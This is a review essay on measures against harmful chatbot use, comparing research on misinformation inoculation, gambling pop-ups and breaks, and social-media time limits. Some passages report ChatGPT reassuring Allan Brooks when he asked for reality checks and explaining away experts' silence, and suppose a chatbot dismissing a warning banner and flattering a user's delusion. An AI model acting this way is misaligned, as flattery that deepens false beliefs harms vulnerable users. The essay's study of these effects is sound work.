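Recognising a manipulation technique doesn't settle whether a claim is true, because true stories can also use emotional language and false ones can be calm. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested the emotional-language video on 7,286 people in five studies, using headlines based on real true and false news. The video helped people spot emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell truth from falsehood only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws attention to whether things are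 true. Even then, the improvement came from greater belief in the true headlines, whereas the aim in a delusional spiral is to weaken belief in something false.

People also have to remember to apply the lesson without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed participants the same video partway through scrolling a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts from the tests of emotional manipulation (d = 0.16). The effect disappeared when the feed also included invented posts that used other techniques, or when it used real tweets. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because flattering replies are mixed in with recipes, code and useful advice.

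The best attempt to measure real sharing was inconclusive. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) tested the video as an advertisement on Twitter, now X, and found no meaningful change in what users posted. But probably only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw it. The researchers also showed that choosing different time windows could produce significant results in opposite directions, which is a good reason to fix the window in advance.

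### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about accuracy without teaching them anything new. In a typical version, people rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline before they decide which other headlines they would share. The theory behind it, which *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* calls the inattention account, is that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about whether it is true. On this account, a reminder lets them use knowledge they already have, but it should do little for people who know a story is false and share it anyway.

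Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 people. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. In the experiments that measured attention, people who failed most of the attention checks showed no significant benefit, so similar prompts in a chatbot may do little for a user who is too tired to pay attention after two nights without sleep.

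Other researchers doubt that the effect is large enough to matter. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* (2021), Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated one of the experiments and found no significant effect among their first 701 participants, then a small one after more than doubling the sample. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline from one headline to the next, but each experiment took place in a single session, so the results show only that the effect can last for minutes.

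### Fact-checkers' labels

A fact-checker's label gives a verdict on a particular post. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false posts, with or without labels on most of the false ones. The labels cut belief in the labelled false posts by almost 28%. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the labels cut belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

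Warning labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes an experiment in which people who saw warnings on some headlines assumed that the rest were accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Explaining a warning may make people trust it more. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated the trustworthiness of notes that explained why a post was misleading at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for plain expert flags and 0.57 for plain community flags.

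### How fast inoculation fades

Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 people across five experiments on three kinds of inoculation: a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game and the video about emotional language. Some participants got a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the difference from the control group as d.

| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
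|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in the booster experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text and the game lost half or more of their effect in just over a week. The video seems to have lasted better, although Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which its effect faded within 48 hours. The best booster for the video was a second clip that explained again how to spot emotional language (0.44). A clip that only repeated the warning about misinformation was about as effective as no booster (0.26). People's memory of the lesson predicted its effect better than their motivation to resist did.

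A quiz can also act as a booster because it makes people recall the lesson. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* (2025) likewise concludes that lasting effects depend on repetition and regular testing.

### The misinformation playbook

In the newest experiment, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined a lesson in misinformation techniques with a guard against excessive suspicion. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their persuasion strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

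The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions, including no briefing, an accuracy prompt, and a full briefing on the strategies with practice examples. The full briefing also reminded people that a claim isn't false just because it uses a persuasive technique. Everyone rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale. The main outcome was the gap between average ratings of true and false claims.

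On average, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (d = 0.15). It widened the gap by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 points for claims on familiar ones. Belief in true claims hardly changed. The accuracy prompt had no detectable effect on belief, which fits the idea that it mainly affects what people share. The result for unfamiliar topics is promising but may not hold up, because people reported their familiarity after the briefing and dropout was higher in the groups that had to study the strategies.

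The same briefing helped GPT-4o-mini far more, widening the gap by 1.29 points when the model rated claims while simulating Americans. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the full briefing, but when given only the strategies, without the reminder, it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones.

### What could carry over to chatbots

Participants in these experiments take a few seconds to judge a stranger's post and lose nothing by calling it false, unlike someone giving up a belief they developed with a chatbot. Prebunking is therefore most likely to work before a person becomes committed to the belief.

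A lesson about one specific technique seems more promising than a general warning. It could show a chatbot calling a deliberately foolish idea a breakthrough, then explain that chatbots have told many people the same thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes something similar for AI courses, in which students experience a chatbot's flattery and mistakes for themselves. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested this properly and that a short video may not be enough. The closest test so far is a small experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which the briefing had no significant effect. Maertens and colleagues' results suggest that if a company tries prebunking, its follow-up messages should repeat the example as well as remind people of the danger.

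A reminder at the moment of judgement could also work in a chatbot conversation. A just-in-time alert resembles a fact-checker's label, and research on labels suggests that it should give its reasons. The research also suggests a risk that users might take every reply without an alert as approved. However, alerts in a private chat may lack some of the effect of labels. Martel and Rand suggest that people avoid sharing labelled posts partly to protect their reputation, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, and nobody else sees what a user tells a chatbot.

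Accuracy prompts are probably better suited to changing actions than beliefs. Allan Brooks was already thinking about accuracy, since he kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks. But even if his conviction had stayed the same, a prompt might have made him hesitate before emailing a security agency, much as prompts make people hesitate before sharing a headline.

Guo and colleagues' results also suggest giving the briefing, with the reminder that persuasive language is not proof, to a model that monitors the conversation rather than to the user. This is only a possibility, because the models in the experiment rated single claims and not long conversations.

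### What probably does not carry over

The briefing helped with unfamiliar claims but made almost no difference on familiar topics. This suggests it would do little for someone in a spiral, who is very familiar with the topic after discussing it with a chatbot for weeks.

The persuasion techniques also differ. Liking, the group of strategies that includes being agreeable to the audience, appeared in only about 5–7% of the claims that Guo and colleagues studied, whereas most chatbot messages in Moore and colleagues' logs were sycophantic. Public misinformation has to persuade strangers, and it usually does so through appeals to authority and fear. A user who had learned to look for those appeals could miss a chatbot's sycophancy.

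Prebunking someone after a false belief has formed could protect that belief. McGuire designed inoculation to help people keep the opinions they already had. If Martin learned about fearmongering and false experts after two weeks of watching porch lights, he might see both in his sister's objections. Nobody has shown this happening in a spiral, and Maertens and colleagues note that inoculation can still help people who have already seen the misinformation. But once a belief has formed, a detailed refutation looks like the better choice. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations appear to work better than advance warnings, and long refutations better than short ones.

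In the *One Dose Is Not Enough* experiment, corrective information about COVID-19 lost some of its benefit when people saw misinformation afterwards. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* suggests that reminders work best when falsehoods are a small part of what people see. In a spiral, what the chatbot writes after a prompt may likewise weaken the prompt's effect.

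Finally, people have to accept the lesson. In *Inoculation hesitancy*, participants thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation, saw little need for help, and were reluctant to take it from sources they distrusted. Participants in most laboratory experiments had to watch the video, but a chatbot user could skip it. A user who has just been told they are a genius may see especially little need for it.

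## What gambling pop-ups and enforced breaks achieve

Gambling research comes closest to testing interruptions of long chatbot sessions, although most of it measures betting rather than belief. Participants in the misinformation experiments judged posts for a few minutes and had little reason to stay longer, whereas gambling companies interrupt people who have been playing for an hour and often want to continue. The companies also record what each customer does next.

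### Absorption and false beliefs

People who play slot machines for a long time can enter a trance-like state and lose track of time and spending. Gambling researchers call this dissociation. It may be part of the attraction, because it takes players' minds off their problems. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) considers how breaks might end this state and how they might backfire.

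Many players also hold false beliefs that keep them betting. They may think they can influence a random outcome (the illusion of control) or that a win is due after a run of losses (the gambler's fallacy). Some gambling messages resemble session breaks, and others resemble reality-check prompts.

However, many gamblers hold the same few false beliefs, so one sentence can address them for everyone, and a losing gambler also has a shrinking bank balance as evidence against them. A standard message can't address a private theory like Martin's, and someone who holds one has no similar evidence that it is wrong.

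### Which messages work in the laboratory

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies of messages that interrupt play. Effects are given as Hedges' g, a version of d adjusted for small samples. Pop-ups had an effect of 0.51 (interval 0.26 to 0.75) on behaviour, such as the amount bet or the number of games played, and 0.41 (0.12 to 0.71) on what the paper calls cognitive measures.

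The second figure does not estimate how far pop-ups weaken false beliefs, because the cognitive measures also included remembering the message, estimating time spent and feeling dissociated. Noticing a message could therefore count as a change in thinking. Fourteen of the 18 studies took place only in laboratories, and only two followed people up, for one or two weeks. Results varied widely between studies.

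In the first experiment of *Impact of Mode of Display and Message Content of Responsible Gambling Signs*, Monaghan and Blaszczynski had 127 regular gamblers, most of them students, play a simulated slot machine for up to ten minutes without real money. Some saw a static sign beside the game. Others saw a pop-up that filled about two-thirds of the screen and stopped play for 15 seconds roughly every three minutes. The text either gave information, such as "All outcomes are randomly determined by chance", or prompted players to assess their own gambling, with questions such as "Have you spent more than you intended?" A control version was blank.

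Afterwards, 54% of people who had seen pop-ups said the messages had affected their thoughts during play, compared with 30% of people who had seen static signs. The figure was 55% for self-appraisal messages, 36% for information and 27% for blank signs. The 27% who said a blank sign had affected them resemble Todkar's participants, who reported being influenced by disclaimers that weren't there.

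Two weeks later, people who had seen self-appraisal messages were more likely to say the messages had influenced whether they took breaks. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported gambling or in scores on a questionnaire about false gambling beliefs. In a second experiment, 124 regular gamblers used a simulated machine in a real venue. They also recalled pop-ups and self-appraisal messages better and reported greater effects from them. An association of gaming-machine manufacturers supported the research.

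Messages about a player's own behaviour seem to work better than general ones. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play a roulette game rigged to produce losses. Messages stating what the player had spent reduced later bets, while generic warnings had no significant effect. The sample was small and the money was not real, but Bjørseth and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 18 studies. The largest effects came from messages tied to what the player had done, such as reaching a spending limit, while the messages that had no effect tended to be general statements about chance.

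### Slogans and signs

The least personal messages have the worst record. Monaghan, Blaszczynski and Nower (2009) ran an experiment with static signs on gaming machines and found that few people could recall the text or changed their beliefs (*Do warning signs on electronic gaming machines influence irrational cognitions?*).

British bookmakers put the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" on their advertisements. Newall (2020) presented three experiments on it, one of them with 1,000 people on a football betting platform. The researchers measured whether people bet none, all or part of their money, and what share they bet if it was only part. The slogan did not reduce betting in any experiment. The only statistically credible effect was in the second experiment, where people who saw the slogan bet a larger share of their money. Each experiment measured several outcomes, so that result could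 be chance. The evidence that the slogan doesn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

The slogan also applies only when people have stopped having fun, so someone absorbed in a game or thrilled by a supposed discovery can agree with it and carry on.

Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) had no gambling industry funding for *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message*. They list academic funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation.

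### From the laboratory to real accounts

In 2011, the Austrian gambling site win2day began interrupting anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a single session, which takes about an hour. The message read "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" and stayed on the screen until the player chose yes or no. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) compared 400,000 randomly selected sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. About 1% of sessions reached 1,000 games. Before the change, 5 of 4,220 such sessions (0.12%) ended at exactly that point. With the message, 45 of 4,205 (1.07%) ended there.

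The paper emphasises that nine times as many gamblers stopped. That is accurate, but about 99 in 100 sessions continued.

In 2013, the operator replaced the message with a longer one written by the researchers. It told players that "Only a few people play more than 1,000 slot games", that the chance of winning does not rise as a session goes on, and that a break often helps. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared the three months before and after the switch.

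| Message after 1,000 games | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Sessions that ended at the message |
|---|---|---|
| None, before 2011 change | 4,220 | 5 (0.12%) |
| Plain, first study | 4,205 | 45 (1.07%) |
| Plain, 2013 | 11,232 | 75 (0.67%) |
| Longer, 2013 | 11,878 | 169 (1.42%) |

Auer and Griffiths attribute the doubling in 2013 to the new wording. However, the longer message was also new to the players, who had been clicking through the plain one for about two years. The plain message had become less effective by then, as habituation would predict. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of better wording from the effect of novelty. Even among the 139 players who stopped at least once after the longer message, 98 ignored it in another session.

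These results seem to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which Bjørseth and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and field studies. This is partly because an effect size can be large even when the event it measures remains rare. A rise from 0.12% to 1.07% multiplies the odds of stopping by about nine, which converts to a d of roughly 1.2. That is a very large effect by the usual convention, and the win2day study is among the five largest in the meta-analysis, yet the message changed the outcome of only about one long session in 105. A company that tests a break reminder should therefore report the share of people who stop, because an effect size alone could make a nearly useless message look very effective.

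*Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also describes a gap between simulated and real settings. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies behavioural science to policy, tested monthly summaries of gambling activity on more than 5,400 people in a simulated betting environment. The most effective version reduced the average bet per round from £3.00 to £2.79, and 90% of participants wanted companies to introduce such summaries. In a trial with a major bank, real customers engaged with the team's messages but didn't change their behaviour. The messages differed from the summaries, so comparing the two results doesn't show precisely how much the effect drops in real settings. Regulatory settlements funded the programme through the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator.

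### Operators' data and researchers' interests

Researchers can study real accounts only if a gambling company gives them access. Malischnig, who had the idea for the win2day study, worked for the operator. Auer is a director of neccton, a firm that works in responsible gambling. Mark Griffiths, who co-wrote both pop-up studies and the meta-analysis, advises gambling companies. His university has received research funding from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling operator.

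These interests don't seem to have kept weak results out of the papers, which report how few people stopped. They may have more influence on which interventions get tested. win2day chose the 1,000-game threshold, and Norsk Tipping excluded most of its customers from longer breaks over concerns about customer satisfaction.

### Enforced breaks of different lengths

A pop-up with a "yes" button lets someone who may not be thinking clearly decide whether to keep playing. An enforced break makes everyone stop, at least briefly, but it could also leave people more eager to play. In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Blaszczynski and colleagues, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Those who then had to take an eight-minute break reported the most craving, followed by those who had a three-minute break and then those who had none.

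An early study of real players also looked discouraging. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths examined 7,190 people whose Norwegian gaming terminals locked them out for 90 seconds after an hour of play. These players returned sooner than similar players who had stopped just short of an hour, and spent more over the next day. But the comparison players had chosen to stop, so they were probably less keen to continue.

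A randomised trial largely resolved this problem. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) studied 21,129 Norsk Tipping customers who, at least once in five weeks, played online for an hour without stopping. The control group kept the site's usual 90-second break. Other groups had breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes, with a log-out button. The table shows how long these players stayed away after they were free to return, and how much they bet in the next hour compared with the hour before the break.

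| Enforced break | Half the time, players returned within | A quarter of the time, they stayed away at least | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19.2% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17.3% |

The 15-minute break evidently led some people to do something else, because if they had all waited by the screen, they would have returned as soon as it ended, whatever its length. Longer breaks showed no sign of making people return sooner or bet more, which counts against the fear that craving builds up during a break. Betting fell by about a fifth in every group, probably because a more ordinary hour tends to follow an unusually intense one.

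The screen's design had a small effect on how long players stayed away. Hopfgartner and colleagues estimate that adding the log-out button lengthened the time away by 24%. Removing the countdown, so that players didn't know when the break would end, lengthened it by 66%, though the median time away was still only a minute. Telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day had no clear effect.

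Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) followed the trial's participants for longer in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*. They report that 15-minute breaks had the greatest effect on "hurried" gamblers, those who had previously returned fastest, but this is true only in percentage terms. A 1,863% increase in the hurried gamblers' typical delay before returning, which was about ten seconds, adds only around three minutes, while the other gamblers' 966% increase adds more than ten.

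Most of the benefit disappeared when the site went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks continued to stay away noticeably longer. A brief trial of enforced breaks therefore seems unlikely to teach people to take breaks voluntarily, although a permanent rule might.

### An hour's break after ten deposits

A much longer break gave a stronger result. In August 2021, the online operator Skillonnet began blocking British customers for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, used Skillonnet's data to compare 27 days before the change with 27 days after. Before the change, players almost always placed another bet that day after their tenth deposit. With the break, they placed no more bets that day in 45% of cases. The share of cases in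 which they deposited again fell from 73% to 32%.

The researchers' way of counting days may exaggerate the effect. If someone makes a tenth deposit at 11:30 pm, the break runs past midnight and any later bet counts towards the next day. This could also explain part of the increase in next-day betting, from 66% of cases to 71%. Auer and Griffiths do not report how often breaks ran past midnight. They found no significant difference in deposits, bets or session length about three weeks after a break.

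A break could also drive customers to a competitor. In the Norwegian trial, about 97% of players in every group still used the site afterwards. The Skillonnet paper contradicts itself, reporting in its results section that more players stayed after the break was introduced and in its discussion that fewer did.

### Changing beliefs without changing bets

Correcting false beliefs about gambling has produced mixed results, according to *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* (2015). Even when the correction works, people may not bet less. Monaghan and Blaszczynski cite two studies in which participants learned more about the statistics of gambling but gambled as before.

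*Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that is a better test because participants gambled with their own money. The pop-ups had no detectable effect on money or time spent at the later measurement. Informative messages did produce a difference in one belief score, for the illusion of control, but a difference in one score among several could be chance, and there was no corresponding change in betting.

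A more detailed explanation may help more. Michael Wohl and colleagues showed slot-machine players an animated film about how the machines work, which helped them keep to spending limits they had set in advance. Pop-ups telling players they had reached their limit also helped, although they explained nothing about luck. The experiments were small. The one that tested both methods had 72 participants, and adding the pop-up to the film brought no further benefit.

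Limit reminders have an advantage over other warnings because they appeal to a decision the player has already made. But they help only people who set a limit. Delfabbro and King concluded in a review that relatively few gamblers set one voluntarily and that the effect on spending is generally modest. Compulsory limits in Norway looked more promising.

Personal feedback can also reduce spending when given outside an enforced break. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) reviews two studies in which students who learned how their gambling compared with other students' reported gambling less. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* (2016), a study of 17,452 Norsk Tipping customers, Auer and Griffiths found that personalised messages reduced actual spending. The same kind of information had no clear effect during the Norwegian breaks,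 so its timing or presentation may matter.

Stopping play for long enough that people leave the screen has been the most reliable way to change gambling behaviour. It can work without changing gamblers' beliefs, and there is little evidence that it changes them.

### When the chatbot can answer back

Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can comment on the pop-up that interrupts it. If Martin sees a banner warning that the chatbot may be agreeing with him too readily, he can ask the chatbot whether that applies to him. A sycophantic chatbot might call the banner a routine notice and his observations about the porch lights unusually careful, so the warning could end up strengthening his belief.

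The chatbot can't explain away an interruption while it is unavailable, which is a reason to enforce some breaks instead of only suggesting them. It could still do so when Martin returns, so a company would need to give the chatbot the text of the warning and check that its later replies support the warning. If done well, this could work better than any gambling pop-up, because the chatbot could answer Martin's objections and keep to the point over several replies.

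The gambling trials also suggest changes to the break reminder. One is to add a log-out button, which modestly lengthened breaks in Norway; OpenAI's original reminder had no button that mentioned stopping. Another is to personalize the message by showing how long the user has been chatting or how often the chatbot has disagreed. Nobody has tested such a message, but if Allan Brooks had seen a count of how often ChatGPT reassured him when he asked for a reality check, he might have questioned the reassurance.

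How well self-appraisal messages work may depend on the user's mood. Harris and Griffiths describe an experiment in which such a message slowed people's betting only when they were losing. Among the Skillonnet players who had an enforced break, 69% of those who had been ahead in the preceding session deposited again the next day, compared with 45% of those with the heaviest losses. People who believe they have made a great discovery feel they are winning, so asking them whether they need a break may have little effect.

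A chatbot user could instead set a limit before the excitement begins, as some gamblers do. The user might decide not to chat after midnight, or might set a test for the belief itself. Early on, the chatbot could ask what would show that the idea was wrong and save the answer. If Brooks had written in his first week that silence from ten experts would count against his discovery, he could have been reminded of this later. ChatGPT could still have explained the silence away, as it did at the time, so the reminder would have to come from a part of the product that the conversation could not influence.

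## What social-media time limits and friction achieve

Enforced gambling breaks can stop people playing without changing what they believe about luck. Social-media companies and researchers have tested milder interruptions, such as reminders that users can dismiss, waits of a few seconds before an app opens, and limits that users set for themselves. Nearly all of these tests measure time spent and some measure wellbeing, but we can learn very little from them about beliefs.

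### Reminders that users can dismiss

TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day. When the time runs out, they can enter a passcode and carry on, according to Valinsky's report for CNN. In TikTok's own test of the tool, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The test became public in October 2024, when Kentucky Public Radio obtained an ineffectively redacted lawsuit filed by the state of Kentucky.

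The effect on some teenagers could be larger than that average, because those who used TikTok for less than an hour never saw the prompt. But average use was 107 minutes, so many must have continued past it.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok did not judge the tool's success by whether it reduced screen time. The first of its three measures was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the state also alleges TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. These are a plaintiff's summaries of internal documents, so they may leave out context that favours TikTok.

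Hardly anyone turned on Instagram's Take a Break reminder, which launched in December 2021 and suggests a pause after a set period of use. It was optional until September 2024, when Instagram's owner, Meta, made it the default for teenagers. In August 2026, at a trial over whether Meta had designed its apps to addict children, an internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers had used the feature at one point (Michigan Public, 2026). A former Meta data scientist named Volichenko gave a figure of 0.165%, according to Platformer. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night, reached 8.7%, according to SBS.

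Meta had published a much more flattering figure in 2021, when Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be true, because out of 10,000 teenagers, 180 would turn the feature on and about 162 would keep it. Mosseri confirmed at the trial that Meta had never told parents or the public how few teenagers used it, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*. He also testified that the notifications "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

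Making a reminder the default ensures that people see it, but TikTok's default prompt barely reduced use. Companies also have a reason to avoid defaults that work. Volichenko told the jury that people at Instagram feared large drops in audience figures if a safety feature was on by default, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Leaders would then have had to explain the drop to their superiors. An AI company that treats daily return visits as a sign of success has a similar conflict of interest when it designs a break reminder.

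### A few seconds before the app opens

Friction makes an action slightly harder without forbidding it. The phone app one sec adds friction whenever a user tries to open an app they have chosen to use less, such as Instagram. It shows an animation, usually for six seconds, to guide the user through a breath, then asks whether they want to continue.

On its research page, the app one sec advertises a 57% reduction in app use. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, who followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app after one sec interrupted them. By the end, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these changes reduced actual openings by 57%. The figure counts openings, not minutes. It also compares users with their own earlier behaviour, so it could include some decline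 that would have happened without one sec.

To find out which part of the interruption mattered, Grüning and colleagues ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people could watch social-media clips. An explicit option to skip the clip reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but a message encouraging people to think about their choice did not. Like the log-out button in the Norwegian gambling trial, this suggests that a chatbot's break reminder should include a clear way to stop, and that a sentence about mindful use would probably add little.

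The effect of the interruption may weaken over time. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed 1.3 million attempts to open apps by 1,039 existing users of the one sec app, who had used it for an average of 13.4 weeks. Users abandoned 33% of attempts overall. Both the number of attempts and the share abandoned fell over time, most steeply at the start.

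The falling share could be a good sign, because if people stop opening Instagram out of boredom, most of their remaining attempts will have a purpose. Several users described this change. But another wrote that "my brain has gotten used to the waiting", which is the same habituation that weakens security warnings. The usage logs can't show how much each explanation contributed.

Almost everyone in these studies wanted to use their phone less, which is why they had the one sec app. Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside the app, so they missed people who had already deleted it. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since Riedel developed one sec and co-wrote both papers, and Grüning is now the app's lead scientist.

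### A trial with Danish teenagers

The best recent trial involving minors comes from a public body. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17 installed a version of one sec. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three interruptions for four weeks:

- The waiting group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social-media app.
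- The planning group had to state each time how long they intended to stay, up to 45 minutes, and got a reminder when that time ran out.
- The reflection group had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, by choosing from a list, but only at every fifth opening.

All three groups could also decide not to open the app.

| Group | Prompts after which they gave up | Change in daily time | Change in number of sessions |
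|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 27.6% | −36% | −59% |
| Planning | 22.6% | −31% | −38% |
| Reflection | 13.8% | Little change | About −8% on weekdays |

Every group was interrupted, but the reflection group is a rough substitute for a control group because its use barely changed. The result was weak partly because the reflection questions appeared less often. But even when they appeared, teenagers gave up only half as often as they did after a wait. This is more evidence that asking people to reflect does less than making them wait, at least when they can answer with a tap.

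The reminders in the planning group seem to have worked much better than TikTok's prompt. Teenagers who reached the limit they had just set ended the session 43.5% of the time. To continue, they had to complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern, and set a new limit. By comparison, about 1% of long win2day slot-machine sessions ended at the pop-up. The difference could come from the personal limit, the extra effort or the use of volunteers, and the trial can't separate these explanations. A chatbot could copy the design by asking users how long they want to chat and later reminding them of their answer.

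Delays at an app's opening screen are suited to reducing constant checking. The Danish teenagers who had to wait opened their apps less often but stayed 40% longer each time. But delusional spirals often involve very long conversations. A six-second wait when the app opened would have interrupted very little of Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT. To interrupt such conversations, a similar wait would have to recur during them.

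In the Danish trial, the gap between teenagers' last use of social media at night and their first use the next morning grew by about 16 minutes with planning and 15 with waiting, though they may have spent those minutes asleep, watching films or lying awake. Since 2024, Instagram has shown teenagers a black screen suggesting a break if they spend more than ten minutes on the app after 10 pm, and they cannot turn it off (Fortune, 2024). There seems to be no published trial of its effect on sleep.

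The effects on time spent lasted all four weeks, although teenagers gave up most often on the first day. The authority recruited the participants itself but worked with Grüning and Riedel. It acknowledges that volunteers may have been more receptive than other teenagers.

### Limits people set for themselves

A limit chosen in advance can help someone who knows they will later want to continue. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Some of them could set a daily limit for each app on their phone. When they reached the limit, the app closed, and most of them couldn't override it immediately. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day.

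The limits reduced use of six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, and the effect declined only slightly. Although nobody was paid to set a limit, 78% of the people who had the option set limits that restricted their use and still had them in the final weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks.

The difference from Instagram's 1.8% is large, but these were volunteers who had agreed to install a tracking app, and the surveys guided them through choosing a limit that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. An AI company that wanted people to use limits should therefore ask every new user to choose one rather than leave the option in a settings menu.

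The overnight delay could be particularly useful in a spiral. If Martin had set a one-hour limit before he first noticed the porch lights, he couldn't have removed it at midnight, just after the chatbot said something exciting. But he could have removed it the next day or switched to another chatbot immediately. He would also have to want a limit. The volunteers often felt that they wasted time on their phones, while someone who believes they are exposing a conspiracy may think their time is well spent.

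Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. This cut use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. By contrast, most of the benefit of Norway's longer gambling breaks did not outlast the breaks. Three weeks of using an app less may weaken the habit of opening it, but this doesn't show that a break would weaken a belief.

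### Less time does not mean greater wellbeing

Less screen time does not necessarily make users happier, so wellbeing has to be measured separately. The Danish teenagers in the waiting and planning groups used social media about a third less, yet reported no change in wellbeing, social connection or satisfaction with social media. The interruptions did not appear to make them lonelier either. The only significant change was a slightly weaker feeling of overuse in the waiting group, and with six measures in each of three groups, this could easily be chance.

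In the American experiment, people who received payments scored higher on an overall index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better and avoid distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Both the payments and the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone.

*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports on a smaller trial, in which 70 iPhone users got either full-screen reminders when they reached limits they had set or no reminders. The reminders reduced time on the apps people found most problematic. But changes in wellbeing over the three weeks did not differ significantly between the groups, though a trial this small could have missed a modest benefit.

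The hours people spend on social media may matter less for their wellbeing than whether they feel in control of their use. In a survey of 3,445 Danes aged 8 to 25, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found a strong link between signs of social-media addiction and lower wellbeing, but the link between total time and wellbeing was less clear. The survey can't show whether the signs of addiction or the lower wellbeing came first.

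### Whether less time would weaken a belief

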